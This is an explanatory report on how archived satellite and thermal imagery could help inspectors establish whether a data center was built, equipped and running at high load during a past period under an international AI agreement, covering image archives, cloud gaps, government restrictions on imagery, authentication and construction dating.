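# Archived satellite and thermal imagery as evidence of past data-center activity

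## What an inspector needs to prove, and why old images might help

A data center is one or more buildings that house large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Satellites have photographed most large data centers many times, and the companies and space agencies that operate the satellites keep the images. Some satellites also record infrared radiation, which analysts can use to estimate how warm a roof or a bank of fans was when the image was taken. Researchers who study international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in both kinds of image because a country that signs such an agreement will want to check what the other signatories' data centers are doing or did in the past.

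Suppose two governments agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without telling the other. In December, an inspector visits a data center where, according to an informant, engineers trained such a model from March to May. The operator says the site was idle in those months, waiting for parts. The inspector can count the chips in the building, but they may not be the chips that were there in the spring. The operator has had half a year to edit the logs and move hardware in or out, and any heat the machines gave off in April is gone. A satellite image from April, however, carries a date and sits in an archive that the operator does not control.

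### Why a training run gives off so much heat

To train a model, a developer feeds examples to a network of billions of adjustable numbers, measures its error, changes every number slightly to shrink the error, and repeats. In a large training run, thousands of specialised chips split each batch of examples and exchange their corrections before starting the next. They therefore work in step, and nearly all of them stay busy until the run ends or something breaks.

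A rough calculation shows why this takes months. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that. With 100,000 of them:

100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 92 days ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

With 10,000 chips the same job would take two and a half years. Whether a run of that size would break the rules depends on which proposed rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a hard limit on training computation. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and this run would exceed two of the four. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, without specifying a number of operations.

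Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Koopmanschap and Barten can therefore use one figure, about 10 megawatts (MW), for both the power draw and the heat output of a facility with 10,000 H100s. The building must shed this heat as fast as the machines produce it, or they overheat and shut down. Large sites remove it with cooling towers, which rely on large fans and evaporating water, or with air-cooled chillers, refrigeration units that blow the heat off through rows of small fans. Both normally stand outdoors, on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can record them.

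IT power is the part of a facility's power that goes to servers and networking. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so it measures how much cooling and other overheads add to the IT power. Capacity is the most power a facility can draw, or the most heat its cooling equipment can remove. Load is the power the facility draws at a given moment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. This figure comes from the server's data sheet, so it is IT power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites, gives a typical overhead factor of around 1.3 in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The imagined site therefore has a capacity of about 130 × 1.3 = 169 MW, roughly what 170,000 American homes use. If half the servers are off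 in July and the PUE stays the same, the load falls to about 85 MW, but the capacity is still 169 MW and the cooling towers look the same. Images give far better evidence of capacity than of load, which causes much of the difficulty in what follows.

### What the two kinds of image record

An optical image records reflected sunlight and looks like a photograph from above. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A data hall measuring 200 by 100 metres fills 80,000 pixels at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but only 200 pixels at 10 metres, the resolution of the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. At 10 metres, an analyst can see that someone has cleared a field and put up a large roof. To recognise the equipment around the roof, the analyst needs a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI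 Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller generally become distinct only below 30 centimetres.

A thermal image records the infrared radiation that surfaces themselves emit, so a satellite can take one at night. Warmer surfaces emit more, which lets analysts calculate a temperature from the radiation. Thermal pixels are much larger than those in visible-light images. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has pixels 3.5 metres wide, and the guide calls this uniquely sharp for a thermal satellite. The same data hall covers about 1,600 of these pixels, but only two on the American Landsat satellites, whose thermal pixels are 100 metres wide.

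High-resolution thermal images do not necessarily give accurate temperatures, though. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, whereas measuring the absolute temperature of the sea surface requires two channels at longer wavelengths, so that analysts can use the difference between them to correct for water vapour in the air. Satellites with both channels have much coarser resolution. Absolute temperature matters less for a data center than for a warm patch of sea, because an analyst can compare the cooling equipment with the car park next to it. It still matters a good deal for estimating power use in megawatts from temperature.

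### Six claims, from easy to hard

"The site trained a model from March to May" bundles together several claims that need different evidence. In order of difficulty:

1. The site existed. One clear optical image settles this.
2. It was equipped. Cooling units, generators and a substation stand outdoors and show up in a sharp image. Servers do not, so the image shows a building ready for chips and leaves open whether the chips had arrived.
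3. It was running. This takes a sign of activity at the moment the satellite passed, such as cooling equipment warmer than its surroundings. Sunshine can also warm a roof.
4. It ran at high load, meaning close to capacity. A site at 40% and a site at 90% may both look warm, and telling them apart requires an estimate in megawatts.
5. It did so for the whole period. March to May has 2,208 hours, and each image covers an instant of one of them.
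6. The work was AI training.

Each claim on the list includes the ones before it, so an analyst can't be more confident in a later claim than in an earlier one. Imagery also provides less evidence for each successive claim, and almost none for the last.

Epoch AI's entry for a Google site in Omaha is a fair example of the evidence available when the subject cooperates and no one is hiding anything. The entry dates the start of land clearing to 25 November 2021, puts the current IT power at 237 MW, and includes five high-resolution images, the latest from May 2026. This is strong evidence for claims 1 and 2, but five images in four and a half years could not support claim 5 for any three-month period. The entry names Google DeepMind as the user of the chips but marks the name "speculative". The computing figures would be the same if every chip were off, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines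 the "compute" it reports as the capacity of the AI chips it estimates to be at a site.

Claim 6 fails for a different reason, which more frequent images would not fix. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image, at 3.5-metre resolution, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a very large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company presented it as a view of true operational activity, and it is about as good as a single image gets as evidence for claim 3. But the machines at Rockdale mine Bitcoin, repeating a simple calculation in the hope of earning digital currency, and do not train AI models. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, relied on SatVu's statement of what the site was used for, because the heat would have looked the same if the building had been full of AI chips. Rockdale is not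 an isolated case. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW, and they add smelters, chip factories and paper mills to the list of large, steady loads.

Finding AI chips in the building would rule out Bitcoin mining, but the inspector would still have to tell training apart from serving finished models to customers, and Epoch AI notes that AI data centers may do both. Training does have a distinctive pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3.1 model, when power use across the data center jumped or dropped by tens of megawatts in an instant as thousands of chips started or stopped together. An electricity meter would record these swings, but a satellite that passes overhead for a few seconds would miss them, partly because the building and its cooling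 water would smooth out the changes in heat before they reached the fans.

Scattered images can disprove a false denial much more easily than they can prove three months of high load. The operator in the example said that the site was idle, and one good thermal image from mid-April showing hot cooling towers is enough to contradict that. The image would not prove that anyone trained a model, and the operator might answer that engineers were testing the cooling that week.

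### What AI verification researchers expect from imagery

Early hopes for satellite monitoring were fairly high. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance and includes satellites among the "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods a country can use without the other side's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues thought infrared especially promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat of the chips is hard to mask. But their table of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

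A few months later, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of both visual and infrared satellite monitoring as "High", with less than a year needed to put it in place. "High" means only that they knew of no major technological hurdle. All their ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they had low confidence in most of them. They wrote that visual images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and may not reliably distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Thermal images might reveal a data center in use, since chips that run constantly under constant cooling could keep the building within a narrow temperature range all day. They preferred to track the chips themselves from the factory onward, partly because a state could spread a training run over sites that each hold 5,000 chips and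 draw only about 6 MW.

Baker and colleagues went further in this direction. They propose resting verification on six "layers", including security features in the chips, sensors attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers. They list satellite images separately, among fifteen supplementary mechanisms that are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent even when done well. They consider the images most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

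Nearly all of this concerns finding hidden facilities, but the December inspector already has the address and needs proof of what happened there. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance, and in every case they class it as a way to detect hidden facilities. They judge it reliable above about 10 MW and useful as a first filter, but admit that the threshold rests on a single analysis, of a classifier whose four misses were all smaller sites. The proposals offer very little on proving past activity. The closest is a passing suggestion by Scher and Thiergart that thermal imaging might help confirm that an operator who promised to unplug a data center has done so. That is the reverse of claim 3, and it concerns present activity rather than past activity.

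According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the six-layer proposal, and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are all hard to determine from them. According to the guide, however, images cannot show the chips but can independently confirm visible infrastructure and construction progress, and can support broad estimates of capacity from the cooling equipment.

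Both sides are right, but mostly about different claims. The reply establishes claims 1 and 2, but not the claim about power consumption. The guide says that optical images are better suited to studying construction than ongoing activity, that they cannot show how fast a cooling tower's fans turn, and that the resulting figures approximate capacity rather than measure energy use. The point about chips is also correct. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an assessment that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operating at one site. The analysts based this on turbines that looked connected, the lack of much construction around them, and earlier tweets by Elon Musk. Claims 3 to 5 depend heavily on thermal imagery, which the guide barely covers and recommends for further research.

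Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of evidence for longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own team of satellite image analysts. Wasil and colleagues cite the agency's routine use of such images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections. Outside analysts have also used thermal images to judge whether plants at Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear complex, were running. The agency does not have to rely on an image alone, because analysts compare it with a state's declaration and inspectors can ask about any discrepancy. The December inspector can work the same way. If an image shows warm cooling towers on 14 April, the inspector can demand the electricity bills, the maintenance records and the names of the people on shift for that date.

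## Collecting the images that exist for a past period

Satellite imagery can show what a data center was doing on a past date, such as 14 April, only if a satellite imaged the site that day and somebody kept the image. To see what a data center is doing this week, an analyst can task a satellite, meaning order it to take a new image of a chosen place, and can order again if a cloud gets in the way. For a past period, the analyst can only look for all the images that were kept and find out why certain dates are missing.

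### The main archives

Five of the archives in the table below belong to government programmes that provide free images. The American Landsat series began in 1972, and Sentinel-2 is part of Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. ASTER is a Japanese instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, ECOSTRESS is a NASA thermal camera on the International Space Station, and VIIRS flies on American weather satellites. The rest are commercial. Airbus, Vantor (Maxar until 2025) and Planet Labs sell optical images, and SatVu sells thermal ones. Revisit is the time between consecutive opportunities to image the same place.

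| Archive | Sensor | Resolution | Revisit | Local time | Images since | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Optical, thermal | 30 m optical, 100 m thermal | 8 days together | About 10 a.m.; nights by special request | 2013; older Landsats from 1972, with regular thermal images from 1982 | Free |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days | About 10:30 a.m. | 2015 | Free |
| ASTER | Optical, thermal | 15 m optical, 90 m thermal | Irregular, on request | Mid-morning, some nights | 2000 | Free |
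| ECOSTRESS | Thermal | About 70 m | 1 to 5 days, irregular | Any hour | 2018 | Free; nothing beyond about 53° north or south |
| VIIRS | Optical, thermal | 375 m at best | At least twice a day | About 1:30 a.m. and p.m. | 2012 | Free |
| Airbus | Optical | 30 cm, 50 cm, 1.5 m | On order | Mid-morning | 2012; 30 cm from 2021 | Paid |
| Vantor | Optical | 30 cm at best | On order | Mostly late morning | 1999, less sharp at first | Paid |
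| Planet, PlanetScope | Optical | 3 to 5 m | About daily | Morning | About 2016 | Paid |
| Planet, SkySat | Optical | Under 1 m | On order | Daylight, varies | About 2014 | Paid |
| SatVu, HotSat | Thermal | 3.5 m | On order | Near noon and midnight (HotSat-2) | June to December 2023, then from April 2026 | Paid; limits on embargoed countries |

Cost is a minor obstacle for a government. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) puts the price of a single high-resolution Airbus image in the low hundreds of dollars. If an image existed for each week of a three-month period, the full set would cost a few thousand dollars.

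No thermal archive offers images that are both sharp and frequent. The data hall that fills about 1,600 HotSat pixels covers only four ECOSTRESS pixels, two or three ASTER pixels, and a seventh of one VIIRS pixel. VIIRS passes every night, but its images blend the hall's heat with that of everything else in a square 375 metres wide. ASTER may have few thermal images from recent years because its satellite, Terra, is old and short of power.

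### Routine coverage and images that somebody ordered

Landsat, Sentinel-2, VIIRS and PlanetScope image nearly all land they pass over, even if no one requests the images. If the inspector's site was standing in April, these satellites imaged it then, months before the informant came forward. Their schedules are regular enough that an analyst can list the dates when an image should exist and investigate any missing images.

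Airbus, Vantor and SatVu, which operate some of the sharpest satellites, point them mostly at places that customers have requested or whose images they expect to sell, so their archives hold many images of capitals, ports and battlefields. A data center that nobody suspected may have no sharp image from the months in question, and even a famous one may have few. Epoch AI's page on Stargate UAE, a site in Abu Dhabi planned to reach 1,000 MW, listed a single high-resolution image, from 16 November 2025. The commercial archives may well hold others, since Epoch AI shows only what it has obtained.

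The satellite imagery industry competes mainly on how quickly it can deliver a new image. In January 2026, Vantor photographed its own sales meeting in California from orbit and had the image on its customer portal in 13 minutes, according to SpaceNews' *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (2026). Fast delivery of new images does not help an inspector who needs to know in December what a site was doing in April. The parties to an agreement could help future inspectors by placing a standing order for regular images of every declared site from the day they sign.

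### SatVu's satellites and the gap between them

An inspector would most want SatVu's archive, but it contains nothing from 2024 or 2025. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and worked until that December, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. SpaceNews' *SatVu to expand thermal imaging constellation with NATO-backed funds* attributes its failure to an unspecified anomaly. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) includes an early HotSat-2 image of the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba, taken on 25 April, which SatVu notes was two days before the Cuban government announced the first refined products from domestic crude. SatVu announced the start of commercial operations on 29 June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

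If the alleged training run took place from March to May 2026, SatVu's HotSat-2 could have imaged about the last five weeks of it, but only if someone had pointed the satellite at the site. Engineers were still commissioning the satellite during those weeks. SatVu has no images to sell from the same months of 2024 or 2025.

A third satellite, HotSat-3, is now working too. SatNews reported its first images on 7 December 2026 in *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). Its launch date is unclear. In August, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026) reported that HotSat-3 had launched in April, but SSTL, the British manufacturer, was still doing final tests on it when HotSat-2's first images came out in May. The newspaper probably meant HotSat-2. SatVu's chief executive told Payload, a space-industry newsletter, that the company hopes to have ten satellites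 and up to 20 revisits a day, so an inspector in 2030 may have a far better archive to search than one in 2026.

SatVu released the thermal image of the Rockdale Bitcoin mine in December 2025 and described it as showing near-real-time activity, but the company had not had a working satellite for two years. If the image came from orbit, HotSat-1 must have taken it in 2023. An image is evidence of activity only at the time it was taken, which can be years before it is published.

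The *Satellite* entry for HotSat-2 in a World Meteorological Organization database gives an orbit that crosses the equator northbound at noon. The southbound crossing therefore falls near midnight, hours after the sun has stopped heating the roofs.

Other companies also sell thermal images, but none as sharp. The German company constellr launched SkyBee-1 and SkyBee-2 in January and June 2025, mainly for farming and climate work, according to ESA's *constellr Overview*. Hydrosat and OroraTech have also put thermal satellites into orbit, for crops and wildfires respectively. Their pixels are tens to hundreds of metres wide, so they add dates to the Landsat record of a single building, but no more detail. In November 2026, *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space* (Kuthunur, 2026) described similar plans at SatLeo Labs, an Indian start-up.

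### How many usable images to expect

Landsat is the obvious place to start for thermal images, because it is free, regular and older than any data center of interest. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 each return to the same spot every 16 days and fly half a cycle apart, so one or the other passes every 8 days. Clouds block both reflected sunlight and thermal radiation, and on average they cover slightly more than half of the Earth's land. For a 90-day period:

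90 days ÷ 8 days ≈ 11 passes

11 passes × 0.5 clear ≈ 5 or 6 usable images

That is an average, and with so few passes the actual number of usable images can vary widely by chance. If each pass has an independent 50% chance of a clear sky, the inspector gets four to seven usable images about 77% of the time and three or fewer about 11% of the time. Some sites lie where the strips from neighbouring orbits overlap, which can double the number of passes.

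If the site were instead in Guizhou, a notoriously overcast province in southern China with a large cluster of data centers, clouds might spoil 80% of the passes. The inspector could then expect about two usable images on average, with a 9% chance of getting none and a 32% chance of getting at most one. In a desert, where clouds might spoil only 20% of the passes, the inspector could expect about nine.

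The same arithmetic gives the figures below for the other routine archives. The ECOSTRESS row assumes one recording every three days, with half of the recordings made in darkness.

| Images wanted | Passes in 90 days | Usable if half are clear | Usable if one in five is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat, thermal, by day | 11 | 5 or 6 | 2 |
| Landsat, thermal, by night | 0 without a special request | 0 | 0 |
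| ECOSTRESS, thermal, by night | 15 | 7 or 8 | 3 |
| VIIRS, thermal, by night | 90 or more | 45 | 18 |
| Sentinel-2, optical | 18 | 9 | 3 or 4 |
| PlanetScope, optical | About 90 | 45 | 18 |

Thermal analysts often prefer night images because sunshine warms roofs and car parks, but there are far fewer night images than daytime ones. Landsat takes them only of places that someone has requested, such as volcanoes, so the archive may have none of an ordinary industrial site. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, provides some more. The time of day at which the station passes over a given place shifts through all 24 hours over about two months, so the night images come in runs, with weeks of daytime images in between. The station's orbit also doesn't go far enough north for ECOSTRESS to cover Luleå in Sweden, where Meta has a large data center.

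The cloud percentage in a catalogue describes the whole scene, which for Landsat is about 185 kilometres wide, so an analyst should not rely on it to judge whether the site is visible. The site may be clear in a scene with 70% cloud or covered in one with 10%. With 11 passes to check, the analyst can open the image from each.

Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night because they send out their own signal and record the echo. Europe's Sentinel-1 collects radar images routinely, and some commercial radar satellites show details as small as 25 centimetres. Radar shows buildings and large equipment but not temperature, so in Guizhou it could help establish that a site existed and had its cooling units, but would add little evidence of whether those units were hot.

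### Gaps that people make

Governments and companies also hold images back, and in 2026 they did so across a region with several large AI sites. War between Iran and a US-Israeli alliance began on 28 February. On 6 March, Planet put a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states. The order excluded Iran, according to the wording published by Al-Monitor (2026). But Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist, reported that on the same day a researcher could no longer find images of the Iranian coast that had been available the day before. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that Planet extended the delay to two weeks on 10 March, and that Vantor was by then also delaying or blocking images.

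On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all providers to do the same, but Vantor told Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no explicit request. Planet's hold reached back to 8 March and, according to KeepTrack, covered both SkySat and PlanetScope. An inspector studying March to May would therefore lack Planet's images for 85 of the 92 days. The area included the United Arab Emirates, where Stargate UAE is located, as is the Ajman data center that the Federation of American Scientists chose as a case study.

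Planet eventually restored its Middle East images, as SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July. But by November, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, was relaying a New York Times account of new pressure on companies to withhold images. In December, the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) summarised another New York Times report that companies were again limiting access at the request of the US government, their main customer, and that the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

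Some restrictions hurt a late inspector more than others. A two-week delay in releasing images doesn't affect someone who arrives six months later. An indefinite hold is serious while it lasts, but the images still exist, and Planet offered to release some case by case. The loss is permanent only if nobody took the image, which a government can cause by filling a satellite's schedule with its own orders. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Pentagon bought all the available tasking in October 2001 on the only commercial satellite that could image Afghanistan at high resolution. Any resulting images belonged to the US government.

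Free archives are less exposed to restrictions, but not immune. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman, after a request from Washington on 26 May. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* notes that a day's delay makes the images unsuitable for following ships but leaves the historical record intact. The decision's legal status is unclear, because two weeks later the Council published a one-sentence notice, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), declaring its publication void without explanation. In an earlier case that may have gone further, Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea appeared to have become unavailable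 to the public, apparently to protect shipping from Houthi attacks.

None of these restrictions concerned data centers, but they show that a government can get months of commercial images withheld just by asking. Since 1992 American operators have needed a federal licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used that power, and in 2026 a request was enough. A country that wanted to keep inspectors from seeing its AI sites could ask its own companies to withhold images too. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance with arms treaties. An AI agreement that relied on commercial archives would need a similar promise not to interfere with image sales.

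Rival suppliers limit what any one government can hide. If US companies withhold images of an area, China can easily supply them, according to Kevin O'Connell, an American space official quoted by NEWSru.co.il. But *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) argues that a state without its own satellites mostly exchanges one dependence for another. The Emirates now control five radar satellites, but Kelevitch considers them still exposed to European export policy because they were built in partnership with a Finnish company.

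Some archives are closed to outsiders. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only within the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Such an archive might contain the night images that Landsat lacks. The owner may refuse to produce an image in a dispute because it would reveal how sharp the satellite's images are and how often it passes. If the owner relied on the image without showing it, the accused state could fairly object to evidence that it is not allowed to examine. The owner can still use the archive to tell the inspector which week's commercial images and site records are worth a closer look.

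### Showing that an image is authentic

An operator confronted with a damaging image may say it is fake. The best protection is to get the original file from the archive and never to rely on a screenshot or a press release. The original comes with metadata that gives the satellite's name, the time of the image, the sun's position and the camera's angle.

An analyst can check the satellite, date and time given for an image against facts that the supplier does not control. Orbital tracking data are public, so anyone can calculate whether the named satellite was over the site at the stated time. The analyst can also check the length of shadows, which equals the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation. A 20-metre cooling tower casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 35-metre shadow when it is at 30 degrees. If a shadow is the wrong length for the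 stated date and time, then the date, the time or the image is false.

Many institutions and cloud-computing companies hold their own copies of the free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, so a forger would have to alter every copy to avoid detection. An analyst can check whether two copies match by computing a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one pixel does.

Images from another provider are the strongest check. During the war, Iranian state-affiliated media released 128 satellite images that they said showed damage to American bases, at a time when current American images were unavailable. According to Kelevitch, the Washington Post located all 128 and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the reporters also laid the Iranian images over the latest Planet images they could get and concluded that the Iranian images were genuine. The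 Sentinel-2 comparison worked even though the pixels are 10 metres wide, because a burnt-out building changes several of them. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian set did not show. Authentic images can still be selected to suit whoever released them, so an inspector should ask each provider for a list of every image it holds of the site.

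AI image generators can easily produce a convincing view from above, so an image that merely looks right is now weak evidence. Inventing a whole scene is still risky for a forger, because every road, field and shadow has to match what other satellites recorded that week. A forger could fake activity at a data center much more easily by raising the values over the cooling equipment in a genuine thermal image. A cooling yard of 100 by 30 metres covers only about 245 HotSat pixels, and the orbit, shadows and surrounding streets would still pass a check.

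If someone altered a 3.5-metre thermal image from SatVu, no other commercial satellite could expose the change with an equally sharp image, and the whole yard is smaller than one Landsat thermal pixel. The evidence therefore depends heavily on trust in SatVu and on the custody of its files. Providers could reduce that dependence by publishing a hash of every image on the day they receive it. With a hash published in April, a provider could prove in December that nobody had altered the file since, but not that the provider had been honest in April.

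## Dating construction and estimating capacity

A data center takes a year or more to build, mostly in the open, and archived images record how each stage changes the site. An analyst can use the dates of those changes to work out when the site could first have run, and the finished equipment around the building to estimate how much power the site could have drawn.

### The order of construction

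The guide from the Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages of construction: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, outdoor equipment, and commissioning (testing before the site enters service). The largest changes are visible even in free images. Epoch AI uses 10-metre Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing and roofs, and buys sharper images to study the equipment.

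| Stage | What appears in the image | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Bare soil, a perimeter, new tracks | 10 m |
| Foundations | A dark layer, then pale slabs | Under 1 m |
| Steel frame | Thin metal lines above the slabs | Under 1 m |
| Roof | One large pale rectangle | 10 m |
| Generators, substation, cooling towers | Rows of boxes, a grey yard, large round fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or better |
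| Commissioning | Parked cars in place of construction trucks | 50 cm, and only indirectly |

The guide gives no figure for foundations, steel or commissioning, so those three rows are inferences from the images its author used.

Some stages of construction are much easier to date than others. Sentinel-2 provides a usable image about every ten days, so an analyst can usually date a new roof to within a few weeks. But an analyst can date cooling towers only to the interval between two sharp images, which may be months apart. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, records three cooling towers at the site's second building on 29 July 2024 and the last towers being finished on 19 November, with no entry in between.

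The layout of a data center's foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the builders planned, which the guide suggests could help in estimating capacity. The roof later hides the foundations, so only archived images taken while they were exposed show this layout.

Converting an existing building skips the stages that are easiest to date, such as clearing land and raising a roof. The company xAI put its Colossus data center in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared, and lists computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips as in place by 2 September, about four months later.

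### Checking a company's dates at Ajman

The guide's main example of dating is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. An image from 3 May 2024, before any announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. On 15 October, Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing a perimeter and a dark line of disturbed ground inside it. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road, which could not be identified in Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels.

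Khazna's next claim does not match the images. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground where the eastern foundations should be. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so the later ones are better evidence. On 28 May and 10 June, workers were still laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer. On 22 August the steel was only nearing completion, and the slab at the eastern end was still exposed. According to the guide, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the visible frame, the announcement was about four months early.

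The opening date slipped as well. In October 2024, Khazna promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, it expected the first phase to open in December 2026, which fits the 18 to 30 months listed as normal in the guide. A Sentinel-2 image from November 2025, after the original deadline, shows the roof still under construction.

Khazna had a commercial reason to overstate its progress, whereas an operator hiding a training run would want to understate it, perhaps by claiming that the building was still a shell in April. An analyst could test that claim equally well with the same series of images.

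### From finished equipment to a running site

A site can look finished for months before its chips are working. According to Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, the first building at this Google site in Iowa had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but construction was continuing and there were almost no parked cars. By February 2025, construction had stopped and there were many cars. Epoch AI put the start of operation in November 2024, midway between those dates, so its estimate could be wrong by nearly three months either way.

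At other sites, company statements help date construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers an eight-building campus in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* covers a Microsoft site.

| Building | Equipment looked complete | Operational | Gap | Basis for the second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs, building 1 | End of August 2024 | November 2024 | About 3 months | Midpoint between images |
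| Abilene, building 1 | 28 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 3 months | Image and company announcement |
| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | 24 March 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 2 months | Estimate, using an Oracle statement |
| Fairwater, building 1 | 26 September 2025 | 16 April 2026 | Nearly 7 months | Microsoft statement |

Oracle stated on 22 April 2026 that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. That is about the IT power of the first two buildings alone, although the third and fourth had looked complete for a month.

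The table gives dates of full operation, and some chips may run well before then, so adding three months to the equipment date does not give the earliest possible start. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, when the first building was still nearing completion.

The earliest possible start of a run depends on the last image that shows the site without enough cooling to operate. Suppose an image from 10 March shows bare concrete where the cooling towers now stand, and the next image, from 2 May, shows the towers. The builders could have installed them on any day in between, so a run could have begun as early as 11 March. If another image showed that the towers were still missing on 25 April, the alleged three-month run could have lasted five weeks at most.

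A missing substation is weaker evidence than missing cooling that a data center is not yet operating. xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips at Colossus in mid-February 2025, but Epoch AI found that the site's second substation was still not quite connected on 6 March. On-site gas turbines could have supplied the remaining power.

Permits provide another check on these dates. Epoch AI judged the second Omaha building operational on 19 November 2024. But *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environment agency (NDEE), lists 16 of that building's 33 main generators as installed in 2025. Either Google started the building without about half of its backup power, or Epoch AI's date is too early.

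### Recognising a data center from the outside

From above, a large hall with a flat white roof could be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies a modern AI data center by a combination of three kinds of equipment. The first is cooling units, which are rectangular with fans on top and sit around the building or on its roof. The second is backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row along the building and may have visible exhaust stacks. The third is a substation, which takes power from the grid and changes its voltage.

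Backup generators are probably more distinctive of data centers than substations or cooling towers, which many factories also have. Google has 34 main generators at the first Omaha building and 34 at the third Council Bluffs building. Bitcoin miners have less reason to buy generators because they lose little when the power fails, so a long row of generators is modest evidence that a site is not a mine like the one at Rockdale. This sign is becoming less reliable, though. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have far less backup power than they need at peak.

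In the United States, a substation is normally an open grey yard full of metal frames and transformers. In the Emirates and China, it is often inside a building, so an analyst may see only the cables coming out. A substation may also serve a neighbouring site. The Federation of American Scientists notes that trucks and loading areas around the edges of a hall, with no data-center equipment, suggest a warehouse.

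Companies reuse their designs, which helps researchers identify sites in harder cases. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for large halls. They confirmed the site by comparing the buildings with Amazon halls they had already found in Indiana.

### Epoch AI's cooling model

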